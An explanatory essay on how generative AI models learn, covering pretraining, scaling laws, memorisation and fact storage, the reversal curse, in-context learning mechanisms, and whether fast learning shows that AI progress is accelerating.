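# How Quickly and Broadly Generative AI Models Learn, and Whether This Shows That Progress Is Accelerating

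## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, video or actions resembling the data developers trained them on. Image generators, some robots and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. The models learn patterns from a very large number of examples rather than following rules written by programmers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after training on enough nineteenth-century romantic English verse, can recognise a new poem in that style and produce another.

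People who follow AI often say that generative AI models learn quickly, meaning that they acquire broad knowledge, master a new task after one or two examples, and apply what they learn in one field to another. Some conclude from this that progress in AI is speeding up. "Learning" here covers several different processes, and a model can be quick at one and very slow at another.

### How developers train a generative model

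A language model is a generative model that handles text. It works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a half-trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over "a", "located", "Lyon" and thousands of other tokens.

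A neural network turns the input into those probabilities. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight or a parameter. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, says the largest models have trillions of them. The weights and the predictions both start out random, and training consists of changing the weights.

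To know which way to change them, developers need a measure of error, the loss. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token was "Paris" and the model gave it 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. Over a text of *N* tokens, the developers try to make the average as small as possible:

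$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it.

Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. An algorithm works out, for every weight *w*, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

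$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 0.3 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.003. One step usually changes very little. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats the step over a large and varied body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. A model can predict the next token well only if its weights hold a good deal of information about the subject of the text. Image and robot models predict other things, such as the next movement of an arm, but go through the same loop of prediction, loss and adjustment.

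Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may therefore follow a question with three more questions, as in an exam paper, when the user wants an answer. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. This is called imitation learning when the examples are recorded demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Another model can provide the demonstrations, as in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

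In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from demonstrations. Training makes the choices that led to a high score more likely. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a maths problem with a known answer. If four of them end in the right number, training adjusts the weights to make the steps in those four more likely. Here an automatic check supplies the score, but on other tasks it comes from people who say which of two answers they prefer. In the simple version of the method, the score arrives only at the end and applies to every step, so on a long task the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, described this weakness to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025).

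All these methods change the weights, but in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples or instructions in the input, does not. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), the robotics company Generalist AI's account of its latest model, gives a simple example. A user shows a language model the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* with its answer, William Shakespeare, and then asks who wrote *War and Peace*. The model gives Tolstoy's name in the same form. The first question and its answer are only input, so no trace of them remains in the weights when they are removed from the prompt.

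### Four meanings of "learns quickly"

A speed is an amount of learning divided by something, and people who call models fast learners divide by different things.

Learning speed can be measured by sample efficiency, which is how much performance a learner gains from a given number of examples or interactions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that models differ from people here, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for twenty years would reach about 220 million words. A trillion tokens, at about three quarters of a word each, is more than three thousand times that.

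How much this comparison proves depends on whether evolution counts as part of human learning. Amodei argues that a model begins as a nearly blank slate, whereas a baby's brain has structure from evolution, so pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. He doesn't accept it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn them well, so he infers that people may have a better method of learning than models do. This weakens the evolutionary explanation somewhat but doesn't rule it out, since mathematics may draw on older abilities such as a sense of space and quantity.

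The same models look very different if we count only the examples in the prompt. Amodei says that after training they are very good at adapting within a long context. The context is all the text a model can take in at once, up to about a million tokens. This count leaves out pretraining, which is fair when the question is how quickly a model can do a user's task, but not when comparing how people and machines learn.

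Often a model has no examples to learn from and has to act and see what happens, so the natural unit is the interaction. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests for general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. It is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, and it is meant to measure "fluid adaptive efficiency on novel tasks" (Chollet, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) uses action efficiency as its working measure, comparing the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median among people who completed that level. Action efficiency is separate from cost, because a model could take few actions but still be expensive to run if it computes at great length before each one.

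An interaction can also be much larger than a single move. Epoch AI, a research group, tests learning from experience in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, where one interaction is a whole playthrough of a board game. "Fast per interaction" therefore means little unless the reader knows the unit. The reader also needs to know about the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and rules for interaction during a test, because notes from an earlier attempt can help only if the harness keeps them.

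The remaining measure is progress over calendar time, or how much better this month's models are than those of a few months ago. Progress can be fast by this measure even if no individual model learns anything. A company might release one model in March and a stronger one in September that had more data, more chips or a better training method. Two common measures of this progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI is Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, estimated from scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

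A model can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Suppose a firm writes its invoices in an unusual house style. Someone pastes three finished invoices into a chatbot and gets a correct fourth, which is very fast per example in the prompt. The model could do this only because its pretraining data held an enormous number of documents, probably including more invoices than any clerk will see, so it was slow per training example. Next it has to enter the invoice in the firm's bookkeeping program, whose menus are new to it. If it opens the same wrong menu twenty times where a new clerk would need three tries, it is also slow per interaction. The next morning, in a new conversation, the three examples are gone and someone has to paste them in again. Half a year later, a new model may get both the style and the menus right at the first attempt, which is fast per calendar month even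 though the old model never improved.

### Copying, generalising and transfer

Sceptics often reply that models merely copy. That word runs together a way of training and a possible result of training.

Imitation is a training method in which the model learns to reproduce recorded outputs or actions. Memorisation is one possible result, in which the model reproduces stored training items instead of applying a rule that also covers new cases. Suppose developers train a model on written-out additions, including 37 + 48 = 85. The model has memorised that sum if it later answers 85 because the line is stored in its weights. If it also gives 8,543 for 3,714 + 4,829, which was not in the data, it has generalised, meaning that it performs well on cases outside its training data. Imitation can lead to either result, so evidence that a model learned by imitation doesn't show whether it memorised.

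In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorised an answer or applied a general rule. Gan and colleagues describe one proposed test, which counts a passage as memorised if a much shorter prompt can make the model reproduce it. They also describe work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces an item together from several partly overlapping passages. The result matches no single training text, but the model may have relied very little on a general rule. This difficulty also affects how test scores are interpreted, because a high score may reflect recall if the training data contained the test questions or close variants of them, a problem known as contamination.

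Generalisation also comes in degrees. The training distribution is the range of cases that the training data cover. A four-digit sum is slightly outside a set of two-digit sums, while an unfamiliar board game may be far outside everything in the training data. Transfer is improvement in one domain that comes from training in another. If practice at addition made a model better at planning delivery routes, that would be transfer, but getting longer additions right would not be, because the domain is the same. To show transfer, researchers need to know how well the model planned routes before the practice or without it. A model that does well in many fields may just have had training data from each of them.

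### The claim in five parts

In these terms, the argument from fast learning to accelerating progress consists of five statements:

1. Models absorb broad knowledge from their training data.
2. They pick up new tasks fast.
3. What they learn carries across domains.
4. This is more than copying.
5. Capability gains are therefore accelerating.

Someone can accept any of the first four and reject the others. A model that had only memorised an enormous encyclopedia would have broad knowledge and nothing else. A model might learn a task in moments because its pretraining included something almost identical. "More than copying" can mean just that the model generalises, which tests can check, or that it understands, and philosophical accounts differ over what understanding requires. The conclusion about acceleration concerns how the rate of improvement changes across a series of models, so a model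 that learns very fast could belong to a series that improves at a steady rate.

Generalist AI makes one of the plainest cases for fast learning. The company writes that its robot model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task "in seconds, from a single example", and that more pretraining makes adaptation "faster, cheaper, and more general". It sells this technology, and it acknowledges that the tasks are simple and short. It also says that adapting the model is closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", a description that a sceptic could accept. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model, the president of ARC Prize described a step change in how efficiently the model learns to solve novel environments. He was combining two of the speeds, since he meant that learning per interaction had jumped from one generation of models to the next.

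Amodei's version of the claim relies on breadth. He told Patel that developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on enough varied skills for general ability to follow. They don't try to cover every skill, just as they don't show the model every possible sentence in pretraining. He thinks AI is "near the end of the exponential", meaning that long and fairly regular progress is about to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He says this progress has gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, so his claim is more that progress is fast than that it is accelerating.

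On the other side, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) concludes that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". The group reasons that focused training could plausibly make models good at its game, but that AI companies have probably not done this. Weak play that doesn't improve with practice therefore suggests that models depend heavily on what their developers chose to train. By October, the group was reporting modest gains from practice in newer models, which qualifies its July conclusion.

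Sutskever's objection is broader. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, but even more so. If he is right, a model's high score in one domain is weak evidence of how well it will do in another. That makes the statement about carrying knowledge across domains doubtful, even where the statement about broad knowledge holds.

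Neither he nor Epoch AI has refuted acceleration, because the case for it can rest on other grounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, bases her case on the work that AI systems already do to develop their successors. If that work speeds up research, and the speed-up compounds, progress accelerates. Her argument does not depend on models learning from a handful of examples, and would still apply if a model needed trillions of tokens to become a good research engineer.

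## How training puts knowledge into a model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and facts get into its weights as a by-product, without anyone entering them.

To observe this process, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts and inserted them into training text. One of them is that Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. A model processing that sentence for the first time can predict "a company that sells" from grammar and from other companies. But it might give "silver" a probability of one in 100,000, a loss of about 11.5 on that token. One training step could raise the probability to one in 50,000 and lower the loss to 10.8. Training on the next batch of text, about football and tax law, then changes some of the same weights and undoes part of the gain.

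*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) recorded this pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The probability the model assigned to a new fact jumped right after it trained on the fact, then fell until the fact appeared again. The jump was biggest for the original wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for questions that combined the fact with others. The model therefore retains a fact only if it appears often enough for the gains to exceed the losses.

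Models learn general patterns through the same steps, and usually sooner, because thousands of different sentences change the weights in the same direction. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which one of 50 "M" words always comes before one of 50 "N" words. They left some of the 2,500 possible pairs out of the training data. After about a thousand steps, a mid-sized model put nearly all its probability on N words after an M word, even for the pairs left out. After hundreds of thousands more steps on the same data, the larger models increasingly favoured the exact pairs they had been trained on and partly lost the rule.

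### What more text buys

How much does a model gain from reading more? The best-known answer comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra loss from the limited amount of text and number of training steps. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

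Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82. That cuts the term by about 18%, but it lowers the whole loss much less. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's group built to test its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the size term is about 0.08, the data term about 0.16 and the total loss about 1.94. Doubling the tokens would lower the data term to 0.13 and the total by 1.5%, to 1.91. Halving the data term would take about twelve times as much text.

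Developers had therefore been building models that were too large for the amount of training data they used. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It correctly answered 67.6% of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the formula's constants by recovering 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitting it. Their β of 0.3658 means that doubling the data cuts the data term by 22%. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed, and rounding in the published paper made the error worse. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, then questioned the form of the equation. Because it adds a size term to a data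 term, it implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. In their experiments, increasing size and data together helped more than adding the two terms predicts. They raised the two terms jointly to a fitted power, and in one set of runs this cut the formula's average error on much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Both sets of constants are out of date because they describe the text and methods of 2022. Developers have since found ways to reach the same loss with less computation, though the returns still diminish. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated. Repeated text is less useful, and *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a later version of the formula in which the value of a repeated token decays exponentially.

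A lower loss doesn't always mean that a model can recall more facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on new documents for 100 passes. The model's predictions of the text kept improving until they levelled off, but its recall of the facts in the documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

### How much a model can hold

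Storage capacity is easiest to measure with data that contain no patterns, because a model can only memorise them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on increasing amounts of random strings until the models could store no more. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

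Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual knowledge instead. They generated biographies of imaginary people, including birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated how many bits a model must store to reproduce the details as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape. By their estimate, a seven-billion-parameter model could therefore hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The 2-bit figure is an upper limit under ideal conditions, in which every fact appeared 1,000 times and the data contained nothing else.

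Neither number holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the capacity measurement with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put its training text at around 7 terabytes on disk, about 2,000 times more. (As plain text, at about four characters per token, it would be nearer 60 terabytes.) The model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens, so it can't be a compressed copy of that text. But at 2 bits per parameter, it has room for 16 billion bits of facts. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data has 67,200 possible values and takes about 16 bits, so the model could store about a billion of them, not counting the bits needed for the names.

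The arithmetic rules out storing all the training data word for word, but a model can still store particular passages that way. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, gave 20 open models 32-token passages from their own training data and checked whether they produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The StarCoder family, trained only on code, did so for nearly 10% of the samples. Rates in other families were up to a hundred times lower. Larger models within a family reproduced more, and in most families code and other rigidly structured text made up the largest share of the reproduced passages. Some of these matches will be prediction rather than storage, since a competent programmer could also complete a standard block of code.

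Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of increasing size and found that the models memorised until they reached capacity and only then began to generalise. They argue that a full model has to save space by storing what many examples have in common. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes the same change in image generators. They reproduce their training pictures when trained on only a few but produce new ones when trained on many, and a bigger model needs more pictures before it switches.

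Wang and colleagues dispute this order because their models generalised first and memorised later. The two findings may be more compatible than they appear, since Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models as they trained repeatedly on one small dataset. A large language model trains on far more text than it can store and processes much of it only a few times. On either account, most of what it learns should therefore be general patterns, along with facts that recur often enough.

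### Why absorption is uneven

A model must see a fact hundreds of times to learn it well. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit. Any statement of the fact, in any wording, counts as an exposure, so a single pass through the web may supply a million for the capital of the United States and a handful for the birthplace of a minor painter. Capacity for useful facts seen 100 times also fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

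Results from real training data are similar. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 in OLMo between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalled it, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In the experiment with 100 passes and its companion runs, several of the rarest entities were never learned by any model. Frequency isn't the only factor, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that a model keeps both learning and forgetting them until the end.

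Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer a question badly when few documents in their training data bear on it. Recent models appear to have stored most rare facts, at least those in Wikipedia, although the usual explanation for the bad answers was that they had not. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears and letting it continue, and whether it could recall the fact by asking plain questions without the article.

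GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Recall accounted for almost all of the gap between popular and obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts about popular subjects and 63.3% of those about obscure ones. Thinking, or producing intermediate text before the answer, narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Storage was the main problem for smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

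I would not extend this to rare facts in general. Developers are likely to include even obscure Wikipedia pages in training, and other sites copy those pages, but a fact that occurs in only three documents on the whole web may well be missing from the weights. A strong model may also sometimes work out the missing words from the article, although Calderon's group tried to exclude guessable facts.

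How well a model learns a fact depends on the order in which the training text states it, as well as how often. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer the question whose answer is A, and called this the reversal curse. A model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there. This happens because reading "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" adjusts the weights to predict "Boardwalk" from "Oasis", but doesn't make "Oasis" more likely after "Boardwalk". The reversed question is a fair test only if the reversed statement is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement, since "Paris is a city" doesn't mean that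 a city is always Paris.

The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and that thinking shrank the gap from nine points to two. Reversed facts were no harder than the others on multiple-choice questions, so the models evidently held the link in both directions but had trouble producing it in reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used a controlled test with artificial relations and traced the failure to word order, not to difficulty understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders nearly removed the failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%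 by changing only the fine-tuning data. The curse applies to facts learned in training, but a model that has the sentence in its prompt can usually answer in either direction.

Knowledge learned in one language can also fail to transfer to another. Gaber and colleagues trained a small model on English and Arabic and measured how much seeing a fact in one language helped with questions in the other. It helped 0.9% as much as seeing the fact in the same language, so a hundred Arabic sentences did about as much for English as one English sentence. At seven billion parameters, the figure was still only 5.9%. They then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, and no knowledge transferred between them. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary during training raised the small model's figure to 12.6%. Frontier models are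 much larger and probably do better, but Gaber and colleagues show that a model doesn't automatically store a fact by its meaning.

### What current models know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It produces three numbers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 60%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 40. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 40 questions it didn't get right.

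Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22 questions in 100 wrongly. That is roughly two thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. It leads despite its lower accuracy because it declines to answer more often.

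OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made its largest gain in the same way. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September, its hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. It came first in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking with a net score of 44, but that score may not be comparable with current ones because the firm removed the easiest questions in October. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the lowest hallucination rate among leading models was 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The lowest rate is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate alone does not show that a model knows more, because a model that declines nearly every question will also have one. Astra's four-point gain in accuracy is better evidence of learning than its 41-point drop in hallucination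 rate, which probably reflects later training in when to decline a question.

### A child's hundred million words

A thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to a common estimate. The 15 trillion tokens in the worked example are about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many. This gap is the strongest single piece of evidence that models learn slowly, but the child and the model end up knowing different things. The child can hold a conversation but has never heard of most of what is in Wikipedia. If a model needs hundreds of exposures to learn a fact, a large part of its training text goes toward encyclopedic knowledge that no child has.

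The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants can train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers reported that the first year's winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly covered grammar and language understanding, for which a model needs few rare facts. Entrants could still use a lot of computing by training on the same text many times, and in 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the amount used.

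Kim and colleagues at Stanford also studied this question for ordinary pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for the best model that could be trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. Repeating the text and using a larger model eventually made the results worse, because the model began to fit accidents of the sample. To prevent this, they used about 30 times the usual strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these measures improved results about as much as training on five times as much data would have. That gain is large by engineering standards but small compared with a factor of 100,000.

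Some people think the comparison is unfair because a child gets more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have read. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the raw amount of data overstates how much there is to learn from it. Children born blind also learn to talk, though sometimes a little later, which suggests that sight isn't what lets children learn from so few words. Pictures haven't helped models much so far either. In BabyLM's 2024 track for models that learn from images and text together, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

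Amodei's reply, evolution, is the better one, but evolution could supply only a limited amount of knowledge. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is roughly a fifth of what the eight-billion-parameter model can store, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. English is far too recent to be in the genome, but the genome can contain a way of learning a language from a hundred million words.

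## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A model may need hundreds of exposures to store one fact in its weights, but once training is over it can pick up a small task from three examples in its input. Suppose a user types this:

```
plum → M4
cherry → Y6
fig → G3
banana →
```

The rule, which the user invented, is to give the last letter as a capital and then the number of letters. The model receives the four lines as one run of tokens, with nothing marking the first three as examples. It predicts the next token, as it did in pretraining. If the input were only "banana →", the model might continue with "yellow" or "fruit". After the three examples, most of the probability should go to a capital letter followed by a digit, and a capable model will produce A6.

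Each example narrows the set of possible rules. "plum → M4" also fits a rule that gives the fourth letter of the word followed by a 4, but that rule would give R4 for cherry, so the second line excludes that rule.

Three lines are enough only because the model has already learned most of what the task requires. It doesn't receive individual letters. "Cherry" may arrive as a single token, so the spelling has to come from the weights, as do counting and the convention that an arrow means "turns into".

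### GPT-3's letter puzzles

In-context learning became well known through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples in the prompt instead. They also invented five word-puzzle tasks that were unlikely to be in the training text. In one, the model had to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

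GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these puzzles when it had only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. The first example raised accuracy by 37 points, and the other 99 together raised it by 22. Examples can show a model what to do, but they don't easily give it a skill it lacks. On another puzzle, spelling a reversed word forwards, GPT-3's accuracy stayed below 0.5% however many examples it had. Examples also helped fairly little with two-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 29.2%.

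Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 seemed to learn the puzzles from the examples in the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples. They left open whether models in general learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise tasks from their training. They also found that larger models usually gained more from examples than smaller ones.

### What happens inside the model

One explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that let its calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Cultramive sells bicycles" and later reaches "Cultramive" again. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the one before it, so "sells" carries the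 information that it follows "Cultramive". At the second "Cultramive", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to locate "sells" and raises its probability of coming next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Literal copying can't produce A6, because A6 isn't in the fruit prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads match things that are alike but not identical. Such a head could connect "banana →" with "cherry →" and help continue the letter-and-digit pattern, though other parts of the model would still have to spell and count.

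Their evidence comes from 34 models. During a short period early in training, induction heads form and in-context learning improves sharply. Models with only one layer can't form induction heads and don't go through this period. When the researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational. The researchers also measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, which covers a lot more than learning a task from examples.

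Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out that the time induction heads take to appear in a simplified model grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, ask what the model calculates, whichever parts do the calculating. Their answer is that it works out which known task the examples belong to. Pretraining rewards this because a model predicts a text better once it has worked out what kind of text it is. With a sum over possible tasks, their formula is:

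$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the probability of each task given the prompt, which changes as examples accumulate. In the paper's illustration, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the task being nationalities, and each example is ten times as likely if the task is nationalities than if it isn't. Three examples make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour. A model could therefore choose very quickly among tasks it already has. The proof assumes that the task in the prompt is one of those underlying the pretraining text.

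Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022 that the model may do something closer to training. They showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, without touching the model's own weights. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the answer to 3. The rule is to double the number, and the layer has to fit *y = wx*, starting from *w* = 0. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives *w* = 1 and a prediction of 3. Further steps give 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the correct answer, 6. The prediction after one step can also be written as

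$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x) = 0.1\,(2\times 3 + 4\times 6) = 3$$

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its question matches the new one. Attention computes this kind of sum, so several layers could perform several steps.

These explanations can partly be true together, because induction heads are a mechanism, while Bayesian inference and gradient descent are calculations that such a mechanism might perform. But they lead to different predictions. If induction heads are essential, a network without attention shouldn't learn in context. If the model only identifies known tasks, it should fail at a task unlike anything in its training. If it runs gradient descent, it should be able to fit a new rule, and the order of the examples shouldn't affect the result of a step that uses them all at once.

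The evidence doesn't fully support any of these explanations. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in small LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, so such heads can't be necessary in every case. They also found that their models' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large language models. This counts equally against a simple gradient step and exact Bayesian inference from independent examples.

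*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more direct test of the Bayesian account, from 2024 work by Falck and colleagues. Suppose an exact Bayesian learner gives a 60% chance that the next answer is "yes". If it then generates more examples itself and predicts again, its prediction should still average 60%, because it has received no new information. When language models were tested this way, their average predictions changed.

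Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on number-fitting problems like the doubling example, and varied how many different rules the training included. Models trained on few rules treated every prompt as an example of one of those rules and failed on new ones. Above a certain number of training rules, models began to solve problems whose rules were not in their training. A model can therefore go from recognising tasks to learning them if its training is varied enough. However, these were small models, and the new tasks were still number-fitting problems like those in training.

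### Recognising a task or learning one

Researchers have changed the answers in the prompt to test whether language models learn a task from the examples or recognize one they already know. Min and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples with randomly chosen labels. A film review that called the acting superb might be labeled "negative". If the models had been learning the link between reviews and labels from the prompt, their accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. The models evidently used the examples to identify the task and the possible labels, and relied on what they already knew for the rest. The Bayesian account would predict this result, since the inputs and the format also help to identify the task.

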